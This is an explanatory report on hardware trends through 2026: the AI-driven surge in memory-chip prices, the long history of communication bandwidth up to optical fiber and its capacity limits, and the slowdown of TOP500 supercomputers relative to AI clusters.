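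Industry revenue gives a broader measure. According to the research firm Counterpoint, as TechRadar reports, DRAM revenue was nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 369% higher than a year before. Shipments rose only about 4%, but 钛媒体's *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* (2026) gives this as growth over the previous quarter, so the two figures can't be combined to calculate the price rise over the year. Even if shipments had grown 20% over the year, the average price would have risen 3.9-fold. For flash, Choi (2026), in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*, reports about 400% more revenue and 14% more bits than a year before, which implies a 4.4-fold price rise.

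### Whether prices returned to the late 2000s

In August 2026 the computer scientist Daniel Lemire published charts showing memory prices back at 2007 levels (TechSpot, 2026). The comparable year depends on which price one uses. Stanford's *Memory Prices*, which extends McCallum's record, uses the cheapest new module on Amazon each month. The nearest equivalent in the Tom's Hardware survey for August is a 64-gigabyte kit at $699, or $10.92 per gigabyte. DigiPen recorded $11 per gigabyte in July 2018 and $70 in November 2007. By the cheapest retail price, memory was therefore back at its 2018 level, not its 2007 level, and adjusting for inflation also gives 2018.

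The claim fits better by late November, when the average kit cost about $21 per gigabyte. In unadjusted dollars, this matches DigiPen's prices of $21 in July 2008 and $22 in December 2009. But US consumer prices have risen by roughly half since then, so $21 is worth about $14 in the money of that time, which was the price in 2011. RAMCloud's *Memory Prices* (2011) supports this date, listing server memory at $12 to $14 per gigabyte in August 2011.

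### Why prices rose so much

Chip makers can hardly increase supply within a year, because a new factory takes years to build and more time to reach full output. They had also become cautious about building after the losses of 2018 and 2019. By late 2025 their inventories were almost gone, according to the research firm TrendForce (2025).

When supply is fixed, the price has to rise until enough buyers give up. Suppose a 1% price rise reduces purchases by *e*%. If buyers at the old price want *x* times what makers can deliver, the price rises by a factor of

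*x*^(1/*e*).

If *x* = 1.3 and *e* = 0.2, both invented for illustration, the price rises 3.7-fold, whereas with *e* = 1 it would rise by only 30%. AI companies are in a hurry and can afford to pay, which makes *e* small. Makers of cheaper goods have less choice, and TechRadar reports that phone and PC shipments fell by about 20%.

Part of the demand is for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Makers stack several DRAM chips, connect them with vertical wires through the silicon, and place the stack next to an AI processor, where it can deliver data much faster than ordinary memory. *LPDDR4 / DDR4 Memory Spot Price Index*, by kevinagomez, states without a specific source that HBM needs about three times as much factory capacity for the same number of bits. Moving production to HBM thus reduces the total supply of bits.

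HBM is only part of the explanation. 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026) reports that HBM revenue nearly doubled over the year, while revenue from ordinary DDR memory rose 500%. AI agents, which carry out tasks with other software, rely heavily on general-purpose processors as well as AI chips. Data centres used to install one general-purpose processor for every four AI chips, and now install one for every two. In Nvidia's new Rubin racks, each of these processors has 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, about three times as much as in the previous generation.

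By the middle of 2026, HBM was selling at nearly the same price per bit as ordinary DRAM, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026). If HBM takes three times as much production capacity per bit, makers were earning about three times as much revenue from the same capacity by producing ordinary DRAM. That should limit how much more capacity they shift to HBM unless its price rises.

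AI and cloud companies have signed three- to five-year contracts for up to 70% of memory makers' capacity, according to *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026). If 70% is committed, a shortage of 10% of total supply would be a third of what is left for other buyers. But the contracts also restrain prices. Price caps apply to about half of all purchases, according to *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026).

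### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Prices were still rising in late 2026, but more slowly. GamesBeat's *Memory chip prices soar up to 90% in Q1 2026* (2026) reported an 80% to 90% increase in the first quarter, while TrendForce forecast 10% to 15% for the fourth. For 2027, TrendForce expects prices to rise 5% to 10% in the first quarter, 3% to 8% in the second, and at most 5% in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). These increases would leave prices 8% to 31% higher at the end of 2027 than a year earlier.

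Pritchard reports that TrendForce expects contract prices to fall in 2028, the same year Counterpoint expects the main new factories to open. But the head of the memory maker SK hynix told reporters that demand would exceed supply even after 2030. Sellers benefit when customers believe this, because customers who expect a shortage are more likely to sign long contracts now.

Recent forecasts have been inaccurate. In December 2025, Counterpoint Research's *Micron Achieves Record Performance Amid Surging Memory Prices* (2025) projected a 2026 market of more than $400 billion for DRAM and flash together, but DRAM alone brought in about $445 billion in the first three quarters of 2026. TrendForce has also made some forecasts that were too high. In November 2026 it cut its forecasts for 2027, though it still expects DRAM revenue to rise 69% to $1.15 trillion, according to 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元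 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026).

### Price and production cost

Production costs did not rise with prices. The Chinese maker CXMT reported a gross margin of 89.5% for the third quarter of 2026 and listed falling production costs among the reasons (박, 2026, *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*). Only 10.5 cents of each dollar of sales went on production. At a 40% margin, CXMT could have sold the same memory for 17.5 cents, and that 5.7-fold price cut would cancel nearly all of the rise in contract prices. This is a rough guide to the whole industry, because CXMT has only 9% of the market by revenue and gross margin leaves out research spending.

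The technology kept improving, though slowly. Samsung's latest manufacturing process yields about 70% more bits per wafer than its process of two generations earlier. A chart of production cost would therefore show continued progress while a chart of prices returns to the level of a decade earlier. When the shortage ends, the price chart could overstate progress, because a return to the contract price of October 2025 would look like a sixfold jump in price-performance even without any new invention.

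Slow technical progress makes such reversals last longer. When costs fell by 36% a year, four years of progress could offset a sixfold price rise even if margins stayed high. At 15% a year, it would take 11 years.

### What memory adds to the cost of AI chips

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimated that memory would take 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. With total spending up 50% in 2027, spending on everything else, including processors and buildings, would fall by about 9%. TrendForce made this estimate in August and later lowered its forecasts, so the fall may be smaller.

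The effect on a single chip is smaller. Each Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of the newest HBM, and two Rubin chips share a general-purpose processor that has 1.5 terabytes of ordinary memory. The table compares the cost of this memory at earlier and recent prices.

| Memory per Rubin chip | At earlier prices | At recent or forecast prices |
|---|---|---|
| 288 GB of HBM | $4,800 | $6,900–12,700 |
| 750 GB of ordinary DRAM | $1,500 | $11,400 |
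| Total | $6,300 | $18,300–24,100 |

The earlier HBM price, about $2.10 per gigabit, follows from Epoch AI's estimate that memory makes up half the $6,400 production cost of Nvidia's B200. The later HBM price, $3 to $5.50, is TrendForce's range for 2027. The table's prices for ordinary DRAM are 25 cents per gigabit, the middle of Counterpoint's range for the years before the surge, and $1.90, the average for the third quarter of 2026. Nvidia may well pay less under its contracts.

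On these assumptions, higher memory prices add $12,000 to $18,000 per chip, mostly from ordinary DRAM rather than HBM. Bank of America's estimate of $6 million for a rack of 72 chips is about $83,000 per chip. If Nvidia passes on the extra cost without a markup, buyers get 14% to 21% less computing per dollar than at the old memory prices. At the 49% yearly growth that Epoch AI found for AI chips, that equals five to seven months of lost progress.

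## Communication bandwidth from telegraph wire to optical fiber

While memory became more expensive in 2025 and 2026, the price of carrying data over the internet kept falling. Since about 1840, engineers have improved the best communication links by a factor of roughly 10¹⁸, a doubling about every three years. They moved from telegraph wires to coaxial cables and then through several generations of optical fiber. Fiber clearly raised the growth rate, but whether it also brought a jump depends on the older systems used for comparison.

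### Capacity and distance

Strictly, bandwidth is the range of frequencies a link can carry, in hertz, but people also use the word for a link's capacity in bits per second. Signals fade and blur as they travel, so a long link needs repeaters, devices that restore the signal at intervals. A link can usually carry more bits per second if its repeaters are closer together.

The bandwidth–distance product accounts for this trade-off by multiplying the bit rate by the distance a signal can travel before a repeater has to regenerate it. A link that sends 100 million bits per second over 10 km has the same product as one that sends a billion bits per second over 1 km.

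### Telegraph and coaxial cable

A telegraph sends pulses of electric current. A long undersea cable spreads each pulse out, so operators had to send slowly to keep the pulses apart. Atlantic Cable's *Cable Signalling Speed and Traffic Capacity* gives a few words per hour for the first transatlantic cable in 1858, six to eight words per minute for the 1866 cable, and about 400 words per minute for one laid to the Azores in 1928.

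A coaxial cable is a wire inside a metal tube, with insulation between them. It carries a much wider range of frequencies, which lets many telephone calls share it, each in its own band. But high frequencies fade faster, so widening the range requires more repeaters. According to a history in SubTel Forum's *Global Outlook* (2026), the transatlantic cable TAT-5 of 1970 had 361 repeaters, while TAT-6 of 1976 needed 694 to carry almost five times as many calls. Satellites could still carry more calls for less money, and by the mid-1970s they dominated telephone traffic between continents.

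### The steps within fiber

An optical fiber is a glass thread that carries laser light. The light stays in the fiber's core because it reflects off the boundary with the surrounding glass. Several separate improvements increased how much data a fiber or cable could carry, and how far.

| Step | Period | What changed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purer glass | 1970–79 | Distance at which 1% of the light remains: 1 km to 100 km | 100-fold |
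| Longer wavelengths and thinner cores | 1980–87 | Bandwidth–distance product of commercial systems | 190-fold |
| Optical amplifiers and many wavelengths | Mid-1990s to 2000 | Capacity of a fiber pair: 5 to 640 billion bits per second | 128-fold |
| Coherent detection | 2003–15 | Capacity of a fiber pair in the Apollo cable: 0.8 to 8 trillion bits per second | 10-fold |
| More fibers per cable | 1988 to the 2020s | Fiber pairs in a transatlantic cable: 2 to 24 | 12-fold |

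Purer glass reduced the light lost in optical fiber, but the gains soon reached a limit. Engineers measure this loss in decibels, and every 10 decibels of loss leaves a tenth of the light. The best fiber lost just under 20 decibels per kilometre in 1970 and 0.2 in 1979. Even pure glass scatters some light, so today's best fibers still lose about 0.15.

The first commercial fiber systems, in 1980, used a wavelength at which glass absorbed and scattered a lot of light. Light at longer wavelengths travelled further, and thinner cores kept the pulses from spreading. By 1987 engineers had raised the speed from 45 million to 1.7 billion bits per second and the distance between repeaters from 10 km to 50 km.

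Each repeater still had to convert the light into an electrical signal, clean it up and resend it with another laser. Optical amplifiers, which became practical around 1989, avoid this conversion. A small laser excites erbium atoms in a short length of fiber, and the passing signal makes them release their energy as extra light of the same wavelength. According to *Terabit-per-Second Fiber Optical Communication Becomes Practical*, one amplifier works over a frequency range of about 3 terahertz (trillion hertz), far more than the electronics for a single channel can use.

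One amplifier can therefore strengthen many wavelengths at once, each carrying its own stream of data. Laser Focus World reported in December 1994 that Bell Labs had sent 16 wavelengths through a chain of 14 amplifiers. SubTel Forum reports that the industry standard was 64 wavelengths by 2000. The 128-fold gain came from using 64 times as many wavelengths and doubling the data rate of each.

Early receivers detected only whether the light was on or off, which gives one bit per pulse. A coherent receiver also measures the phase of the light wave, meaning where it is in its cycle. If a receiver can tell apart 16 combinations of strength and phase, each pulse carries four bits, and using two perpendicular polarisations doubles that to eight. Only the equipment on shore has to change, so the owners of Apollo, a seabed cable that opened in 2003, could raise its capacity tenfold.

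The most recent step is to put several cores in one fiber. *World Record Achieved in Transmission Capacity and Distance* (2025), from the Japanese research institute NICT, describes an experiment in which a standard-width fiber with 19 cores carried about 1,000 trillion bits per second over 1,808 km. The cores are so close together that their signals mix, and a processor at the receiving end has to separate them. Each core carried about 54 trillion bits per second, well below what a single-core fiber has achieved over short distances.

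### Whether fiber brought a jump

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) looked for jumps in the bandwidth–distance product from 1840 to 2015, using a chart by the optics researcher Govind Agrawal. If earlier progress was exponential, fiber was 27 years ahead of trend, and the next two or three systems may also count as substantial jumps. If progress followed a double exponential, there was no jump of more than ten years. AI Impacts preferred the double exponential because it fits the whole period well. Since January 2023 the page has carried a notice of uncorrected errors, which AI Impacts thinks probably don't affect its conclusion.

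A good fit to the past is weak support for the double exponential, as it was for computing. Agrawal himself describes exponential growth that became faster around 1977. A double exponential also requires growth to keep speeding up, but growth later slowed. In laboratory experiments, the product doubled about every year from 1975 to 2000. Laser Focus World reported a record of 2.15 × 10¹⁵ bit-kilometres per second in 1999, and NICT set a record for standard-width fiber of 1.86 × 10¹⁸ in 2025. That is an 870-fold gain in 26 years, or about 30% a year.

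A better reason to doubt the 27-year jump is that the chart shows broad types of technology but omits the minor improvements to each. If engineers improved coaxial cable tenfold after its point on the chart, the jump to the first fiber would include that gain.

The best coaxial system, from 1975, sent 274 million bits per second with repeaters about 1 km apart. The first commercial fiber system sent 45 million bits per second over 10 km, so its bit rate multiplied by distance was only 1.6 times as high. AI Impacts puts fiber's real advantage at no more than about twofold, or roughly six years of progress at the pre-fiber rate of 11% a year. A 27-year jump at that rate would be a 17-fold advantage. Six years probably overstates the jump, because five years passed between the two systems and the old trend predicted a 1.7-fold gain over that time. The first commercial fiber system was therefore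 almost exactly on trend.

How smooth progress in communication looks depends heavily on whether it is measured by message delay or capacity. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* estimates that the telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866, which replaced letters carried by ship, were jumps equal to 2,085 and 1,335 years of progress at the previous rate.

### Capacity across the Atlantic since 1956

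Transatlantic cables cover similar distances, so their capacities are easy to compare. The table combines figures from SubTel Forum and Atlantic Cable, with each telephone channel on the two copper cables counted as 64,000 bits per second.

| Cable | Year | Bits per second | Yearly growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAT-1 (copper) | 1956 | 2.3 million | – |
| TAT-6 (copper) | 1976 | 256 million | 27% |
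| TAT-8 (first fiber) | 1988 | 560 million | 7% |
| TAT-12/13 | 1996 | 10 billion | 43% |
| TGN, one of two cables | 2001 | 2.5 trillion | 200% |
| Hibernia Express | 2015 | 53 trillion | 24% |
| Amitié | 2023 | 322 trillion | 25% |

Over the whole period, capacity per cable grew by about 32% a year. The switch to fiber did not produce a jump here either. In 1988, the fiber cable TAT-8 carried 8,000 telephone channels, twice as many as TAT-6 in 1976, whereas the trend from 1956 to 1976 would have given 17 times as many. Atlantic Cable lists 40,000 channels for TAT-8, probably because it counts several compressed calls per channel, but even that is only ten times as many as TAT-6.

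AI Impacts also found no jump of more than ten years' progress in transatlantic capacity from 1956 to 2018. It found unusually fast growth between 1996 and 2001, followed by 15 years of stagnation, and suggested the dot-com bubble might explain both. The history of the cables supports this explanation. Optical amplifiers and multiple wavelengths made the fast growth possible, and over-optimistic forecasts of internet traffic led investors to pay for far more capacity than anyone needed. When the expected revenue did not come, several owners sold their cables for a fraction of what they had cost. TAT-8 and TAT-9 closed after about half of their planned 25 years because they were no longer economical to run.

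After Apollo opened in 2003, no other transatlantic cable opened until 2015. But a chart that dates capacity by when each cable opened exaggerates the stagnation, because it misses upgrades to existing cables. Apollo's capacity grew tenfold over those 12 years, or 21% a year, which is not far below the growth rate since 2015.

Cable construction has been much less smooth than growth in capacity. *Technology-Driven Cable Market Cycles* (Chesnoy, 2026) finds that the length of undersea cable entering service varied more than tenfold between good and bad years. New technologies set off building booms, but they can also cause slumps before they arrive. In the early 1990s, customers put off buying cables to wait for optical amplifiers.

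Another boom is under way. TeleGeography (2024), a telecommunications research firm, lists a new North Atlantic cable for almost every year from 2015 to 2024 and another planned for 2026. Worldwide, about 15 undersea cables opened in 2025, and Miller (2025), in *What to Know About Transport Networks in 2026*, expected nearly 40 more in 2026.

The Atlantic may still run short of capacity. *Atlantic crossings* (Blackman, 2026) reports a Google manager's estimate that seven of the 21 cables will be retired fairly soon. The head of EXA Infrastructure, which sells capacity to other companies, expects a severe shortage from late 2027. EXA would profit from higher prices, so its forecast is not neutral. But Google and Meta now build most new cables mainly for their own traffic, so smaller buyers could face a shortage even while total capacity grows.

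### What it costs to carry data

The longest price record is for transit, a service in which one network pays another to connect it to the rest of the internet. Sellers quote a monthly price for each megabit (million bits) per second. The figures below are not adjusted for inflation.

| Market | Period | Change in price | Yearly growth in capacity per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1998–2010 | $1,200 to $5 | 58% |
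| London | 2008–13 | $13 to $1.50 | 54% |
| Cities worldwide | 2023–26 | Down 17% a year | 20% |
| London, New York and Singapore | 2023–26 | Down 11–13% a year | 12–15% |

The American prices come from DrPeering's *A Business Case for Peering in 2010*, the earlier London prices from Fierce Network's *IP transit prices fall sharply*, and the recent rates from *IP Transit Pricing in 2026* (Boudreau, 2026). Boudreau also gives a typical price of $0.08 for the largest connections in major American and European cities. Compared with London's $1.50 in 2013, that implies that capacity per dollar grew about 25% a year. The fast period therefore ended some time after 2010, several years after the slowdown in processors.

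Prices kept falling through the crash of 2001. The American price dropped from $675 in 2000 to $120 in 2003, even though hardly anyone was building fiber, because owners with too much capacity were competing for customers. In memory chips, by contrast, a shortage pushed prices up while the technology kept improving.

Transit prices also depend on routers and on competition between sellers, so the prices of leases on individual routes are a closer measure of what fiber costs. TeleGeography's *The State of the Network* (2026) reports that leasing 100 billion bits per second between London and New York cost about $5,500 a month at the end of 2024, or 5.5 cents per megabit per second. Across the main global routes, prices fell by an average of 11% a year from 2021. They fell by 25% a year between Miami and São Paulo, but by only 2% between Marseille and Singapore. New cables on that route have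 to cross the Red Sea, where attacks on ships and disputes over permits have delayed construction.

### The Shannon limit

In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon showed that the capacity of a noisy channel cannot exceed

*C* = *W* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*),

where *C* is the capacity in bits per second, *W* the range of frequencies in hertz, and *S*/*N* the strength of the signal relative to the noise. Doubling *W* doubles the capacity as long as *S*/*N* stays the same. A stronger signal helps much less because of the logarithm. To go from four bits per second per hertz to eight, *S*/*N* has to rise from 15 to 255, a 17-fold increase.

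Intense light also slightly changes how a fiber's glass bends light, so signals at different wavelengths start to distort one another. Beyond a certain power, a stronger signal lowers the fiber's capacity. *Nonlinear limits to the information capacity of optical fiber communications* gave what appear to be the first systematic estimates of this limit on capacity. In 2025 NICT estimated the limit at about 250 trillion bits per second for a standard single-core fiber.

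Experiments have already passed that figure. NICT's *World Record* (2026) reports 450 trillion bits per second through 39 km of ordinary fiber already installed in London. The team increased *W* by using 42.4 terahertz of spectrum, while commercial systems use at most about 10. New amplifiers made the extra bands usable. The result assumes ideal error correction, so a working system would carry somewhat less. The limit of 250 trillion applied only to the bands that engineers expected to use.

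Not much spectrum is left to add, however, because the London experiment already used five of the six bands in which glass loses little light. NICT's records for a single-core fiber were 402 trillion bits per second in 2024, 430 trillion in 2025 and 450 trillion in 2026, growth of only 6% a year. Commercial cables have more room to improve, since a fiber pair in Amitié carried 24 trillion in a 2025 trial. But transoceanic cables cannot come close to the London figure, because light picks up far more noise and distortion crossing an ocean than it does in 39 km.

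Once each fiber is near its limit, capacity can grow only as fast as companies add fibers or cores. *Connecting the AI Revolution* (Mauldin, 2026) forecasts that international bandwidth in use will grow by 24% a year from 2025 to 2035, or 8.6-fold. If a fiber pair carried no more in 2035 than it does now, a 24-pair cable would need about 206 pairs to keep up, or companies would need nearly nine times as many cables.

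This would also slow the fall in the cost per bit. Adding a 64th wavelength was very cheap because it could use the same glass and amplifiers as the first 63. An additional fiber needs its own glass and amplification, and shares only the cable and the cost of laying it. Fibers with many cores could recover part of the earlier saving if one amplifier for all the cores costs less than separate ones.

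## Supercomputer performance and its slowdown

A supercomputer uses a fast network to join thousands of processors into one machine. TOP500 has ranked the 500 fastest known machines every June and November since 1993. Their combined speed grew by about 84% a year until 2013, and by about 40% a year from then until November 2026. The rankings measure speed, not price, so both growth rates reflect changes in owners' spending as well as cheaper computing.

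### The Linpack test

In TOP500's test, High Performance Linpack, a machine solves a large system of linear equations in which nearly every unknown appears in every equation. The standard method, eliminating one unknown after another, takes about (2/3)*n*³ floating-point operations for *n* equations, and the score is that number divided by the time taken. LineShine, the Chinese machine that has led the list since June 2026, scored 2.198 exaflop/s (an exaflop/s is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and a petaflop/s is 10¹⁵). At that rate, solving 20 million equations would take about 40 minutes.

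Elimination consists mostly of matrix multiplication, so the processors seldom wait for data. LineShine reached 80% of its theoretical peak, according to the figures in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). A second test, HPCG, uses equations that each contain only a few of the unknowns, so the computer spends most of its time moving data. LineShine also ranks first on HPCG, but its score of 22 petaflop/s is 1% of its Linpack score. Japan's 2020 machine Fugaku has a fifth of LineShine's Linpack score but 73% of its HPCG score. Linpack is therefore a poor guide to how much faster programs like HPCG have become.

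### When growth slowed

Analysts usually track the performance of the top machine, the 500th machine and all 500 combined. The table gives each in FLOP/s, with the yearly growth since the previous row in brackets.

| List | Top machine | 500th machine | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | 6.0 × 10¹⁰ | 4.2 × 10⁸ | 1.1 × 10¹² |
| June 2008 | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ (92%) | 9.0 × 10¹² (94%) | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ (85%) |
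| June 2013 | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ (101%) | 9.7 × 10¹³ (61%) | 2.2 × 10¹⁷ (80%) |
| November 2026 | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ (36%) | 2.9 × 10¹⁵ (29%) | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ (40%) |

Performance growth slowed first for the 500th machine, from about 2008. A few very large machines kept the record and the list's total performance growing at nearly the old pace until 2013. The choice of end date affects the growth rate less in the early years. From the first list to the end of 2006, the record grew by just under 88% a year.

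The top score rose about eight-million-fold, from 143 billion FLOP/s in June 1994 to 1.19 exaflop/s in June 2023, which is 73% a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) cites a much lower finding of 45% a year between 1994 and 2023. That rate would have raised the record only about 48,000-fold, and it is closer to the pace since 2013.

The record rises only when someone buys a faster machine, so it stays flat and then jumps. The sum is smoother because owners buy their machines at different times. When Japan's Earth Simulator entered the list in June 2002, it raised the record fivefold but added only about 27% to the previous sum. Ten machines now supply half of the sum, though, so it evens out individual purchases less than a list of 500 would suggest. The sum rose by 25% between November 2025 and June 2026, and LineShine supplied nearly 60% of that increase.

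The next list showed how much that had depended on one machine. TOP500 (2026) reported in November that the top ten had not changed since June and that only 27 of the 500 machines were new, by far the fewest ever. According to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026), the list's combined performance rose by 4.4% in those months to 19.57 exaflop/s, and about two-fifths of the gain came from one new South Korean machine, HANGANG.

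The lower end of the list has slowed more than the top. *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (2026) reports that in June 2024 the list's combined performance was 8.21 exaflop/s and the 500th machine's was 2.13 petaflop/s. Since then, combined performance has grown by 43% a year and the 500th machine's by only 13%.

### How large the record steps were

The Earth Simulator scored 35.9 trillion FLOP/s, against 7.2 trillion for the previous leader, the American machine ASCI White. The record had been growing by 82% a year, a logarithmic rate of 0.60, and a year had passed since ASCI White set its best score. By AI Impacts' rule, the jump is

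ln(35.9 / 7.2) / 0.60 − 1 ≈ 1.7 years.

A ten-year jump would have required a machine about 400 times as fast as the trend.

The table applies the same rule to other large steps. The baseline starts in 1993 for the first two machines and in 2013 for the last two.

| Machine | Date | Gain over previous record | Earlier growth per year | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth Simulator | June 2002 | 5.0-fold | 82% | 1.7 years |
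| K computer (Japan) | June 2011 | 3.2-fold | 85% | 1.3 years |
| Fugaku | June 2020 | 2.8-fold | 28% | 3.2 years |
| LineShine | June 2026 | 1.2-fold | 38% | None |

Fugaku's jump looks the largest only because growth had been slow. With a baseline that starts in 1993, it shrinks to about ten months.

The Earth Simulator also fell behind the old trend while it still held the record. By November 2004, when IBM's BlueGene/L overtook it, the trend had reached about 56 trillion FLOP/s, which was well above the Earth Simulator's speed and only slightly below BlueGene/L's 70.7 trillion. The Earth Simulator's fivefold jump had alarmed American officials, but it changed the long-run curve very little.

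### What leading machines cost

Part of the Earth Simulator's jump in speed came from a bigger budget. Press reports put its price at about $400 million, compared with $110 million for ASCI White. If those prices are right, Japan spent 3.6 times as much for five times the speed, and price-performance improved by about 40%, less than the 82% by which the speed record had typically grown in a year.

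Cost figures for such machines are rough, because contract prices can include several years of operation and governments often get discounts. Pilz and colleagues give a cost of about $200 million in 2025 dollars for Summit, the American machine that led the list from 2018. The other prices below are not adjusted for inflation. Those for Frontier and El Capitan are the approximate contract values that the US Department of Energy announced.

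| Machine | First listed | Cost | Linpack score (trillion FLOP/s) | Cost per trillion FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI White | 2000 | $110 million | 7.2 | $15 million |
| Earth Simulator | 2002 | $400 million | 35.9 | $11 million |
| Summit | 2018 | $200 million | 148,600 | $1,350 |
| Frontier | 2022 | $600 million | 1,353,000 | $440 |
| El Capitan | 2024 | $600 million | 1,809,000 | $330 |

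Performance per dollar slowed along with total performance. It grew by about 76% a year from the Earth Simulator to Summit, then by about 26% a year from Summit to El Capitan. The Earth Simulator used expensive custom processors, which probably exaggerates the first rate, and five machines make a very small sample. But the choice of the Earth Simulator alone can't explain the slowdown, since starting from ASCI White gives nearly the same early rate.

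### Causes of the slowdown

The sum in November 2026 was about one-fortieth of what it would have been if growth had continued at its pre-2013 rate. Several causes contributed, and they are easier to tell apart if we estimate how much of the 40-fold shortfall each could explain.

After Dennard scaling ended, each new generation of chips saved less energy per operation, so faster machines needed more power and came closer to power limits. Tianhe-2, the leader in 2013, drew 17.8 megawatts during the test, and LineShine draws 42.2. Record performance rose 65-fold between the two machines, the product of a roughly 27-fold gain in energy efficiency and a 2.4-fold increase in power. If the record had kept growing at its earlier pace, a machine as efficient as LineShine would have needed about 4.7 gigawatts to hold it in 2026, more than 100 times what LineShine draws.

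The energy efficiency of supercomputers has recently almost stopped improving for 64-bit work. Pilz and colleagues report that the efficiency of the best listed machine rose from 4.5 billion FLOP/s per watt in 2013 to 65 billion in 2023, or 31% a year. The best machine on the June 2026 list reached 73 billion, only 13% more than in 2023. One likely reason is that chip designers have shifted space to shorter number formats.

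Owners also keep their machines longer. In June 2008, about 300 of the 500 machines were new to the list, compared with 27 in November 2026. At the latest pace, replacing all 500 would take more than nine years. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) links the low turnover to AI data centres, which are absorbing new hardware. But longer use slows the growth of total performance only while the average age of the machines is rising. If new machines improve by 40% a year, adding two years to the average age halves the total, and growth then resumes at its old rate. Longer use would therefore explain only a small part of the 40-fold shortfall.

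An owner can compensate for weaker chips only as far as the budget allows. Pilz and colleagues note that government projects historically dominated the list and that their budgets rose slowly. Frontier and El Capitan were announced in the same year and had about the same contract value, so nearly all of the performance gain from one to the other came from better hardware.

The last cause is that owners do not have to submit their machines. Running Linpack ties up engineers and expensive hardware, and companies may not want competitors to know how much computing they have. Pilz and colleagues report that Chinese owners stopped submitting in 2022, presumably to avoid scrutiny and US sanctions. A Chinese machine, LineShine, has since been submitted and ranked first, but TOP500 says that no other big Chinese system was reported in November. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top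 spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) counts 18 Chinese machines on the list and 163 American ones.

Unlisted machines would need about 40 times the combined speed of the listed ones to explain the whole gap in the sum. Secret scientific machines could not plausibly add up to that much, but AI companies own clusters large enough to change the record.

### AI clusters outside the list

Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers, which they estimate at 10% to 20% of world capacity. From 2019 to early 2025, the 16-bit performance of the ten leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year. The number of chips per system and the performance of each chip each grew about 1.6-fold a year. Performance grew 2.7-fold a year for companies' systems and 1.9-fold for those of governments and universities.

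Most of this growth came from higher spending. Performance rose 2.5-fold a year, but the hardware cost of the leading systems rose 1.9-fold a year after inflation, so performance per dollar grew by about 32% a year (2.5 / 1.9). Measured in logarithms, spending accounts for 70% of the growth. The 32% is close to the long-run rates for graphics chips and far below the growth in the performance of the largest AI clusters, which includes the effect of higher spending.

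The 2.5-fold rate describes ten leading systems together, and the record grew more slowly. Summit led in 2019 with 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips. Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Tennessee, led in March 2025 with 200,000 newer chips. It was about 57 times as fast as Summit at 16-bit arithmetic, a growth rate of 93% a year. (Pilz and colleagues print a speed for Summit that is ten times too high, but the right speed can be worked out from its chip count and their own comparison of the two systems.) Summit was unusually large for its time and so well above the group's trend. Over the same six years, TOP500's record grew by about 49% a year, from Summit's 148.6 petaflop/s (as reported by CDRinfo) to El Capitan's 1,742.

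### Why the two kinds of score do not compare

Pilz and colleagues put El Capitan at 22% of Colossus's speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which makes Colossus about 4.5 times as fast. Dividing Colossus's 16-bit speed of 200 exaflop/s by El Capitan's Linpack score at the time, 1.742 exaflop/s, gives a misleading factor of 115, because Linpack uses 64-bit arithmetic.

The error arises partly because AI figures usually add up the theoretical peak of every chip, whereas Linpack measures a speed that the whole machine actually reached. AI figures also usually count 16-bit operations, which chips perform much faster than the 64-bit operations Linpack uses. No fixed factor converts one figure to the other, because chips differ in how much space they give to each type of operation. Microsoft's Eagle, one of the few AI clusters on the list, has a Linpack score only 27% above Fugaku's, but it is nearly seven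 times as fast with 8-bit numbers, since Fugaku has no chips designed for them.

A test called HPL-MxP partly bridges the two. A machine first solves the equations with short numbers, which is fast but inexact, then calculates the remaining error and corrects the answer until it is as accurate as a 64-bit solution. Some machines gain much more from this method than others, which changes their ranking. El Capitan scored 16.7 exaflop/s, 9.6 times its Linpack score at the time. LineShine gained 3.6-fold and came fourth. A Japanese cluster of Nvidia's B200 chips, 21st on the main list, gained 24-fold.

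Eagle also allows a rough estimate of what Colossus would have scored on Linpack. Eagle's 8-bit speed corresponds to about 14,500 H100 chips, and it reached 561 petaflop/s on Linpack. Colossus had about 14 times as many chips of the same family. With the same performance per chip, it would have reached about 7.7 exaflop/s, 3.5 times the score LineShine achieved more than a year later. With Colossus included, the record would have grown by about 59% a year from 2013 to early 2025. Missing submissions therefore make the slowdown look worse than it was, but 59% is well below the 94% a year of the first 20 years.

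The gap has probably widened since. Cottier (2026), in *Largest AI Data Center*, found that the record computing capacity of a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. The total supply of new AI computing grew more slowly, at about 2.5-fold a year according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so the largest sites were taking a growing share. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* listed Colossus 2 as the largest, with about 14 times the capacity of Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia.

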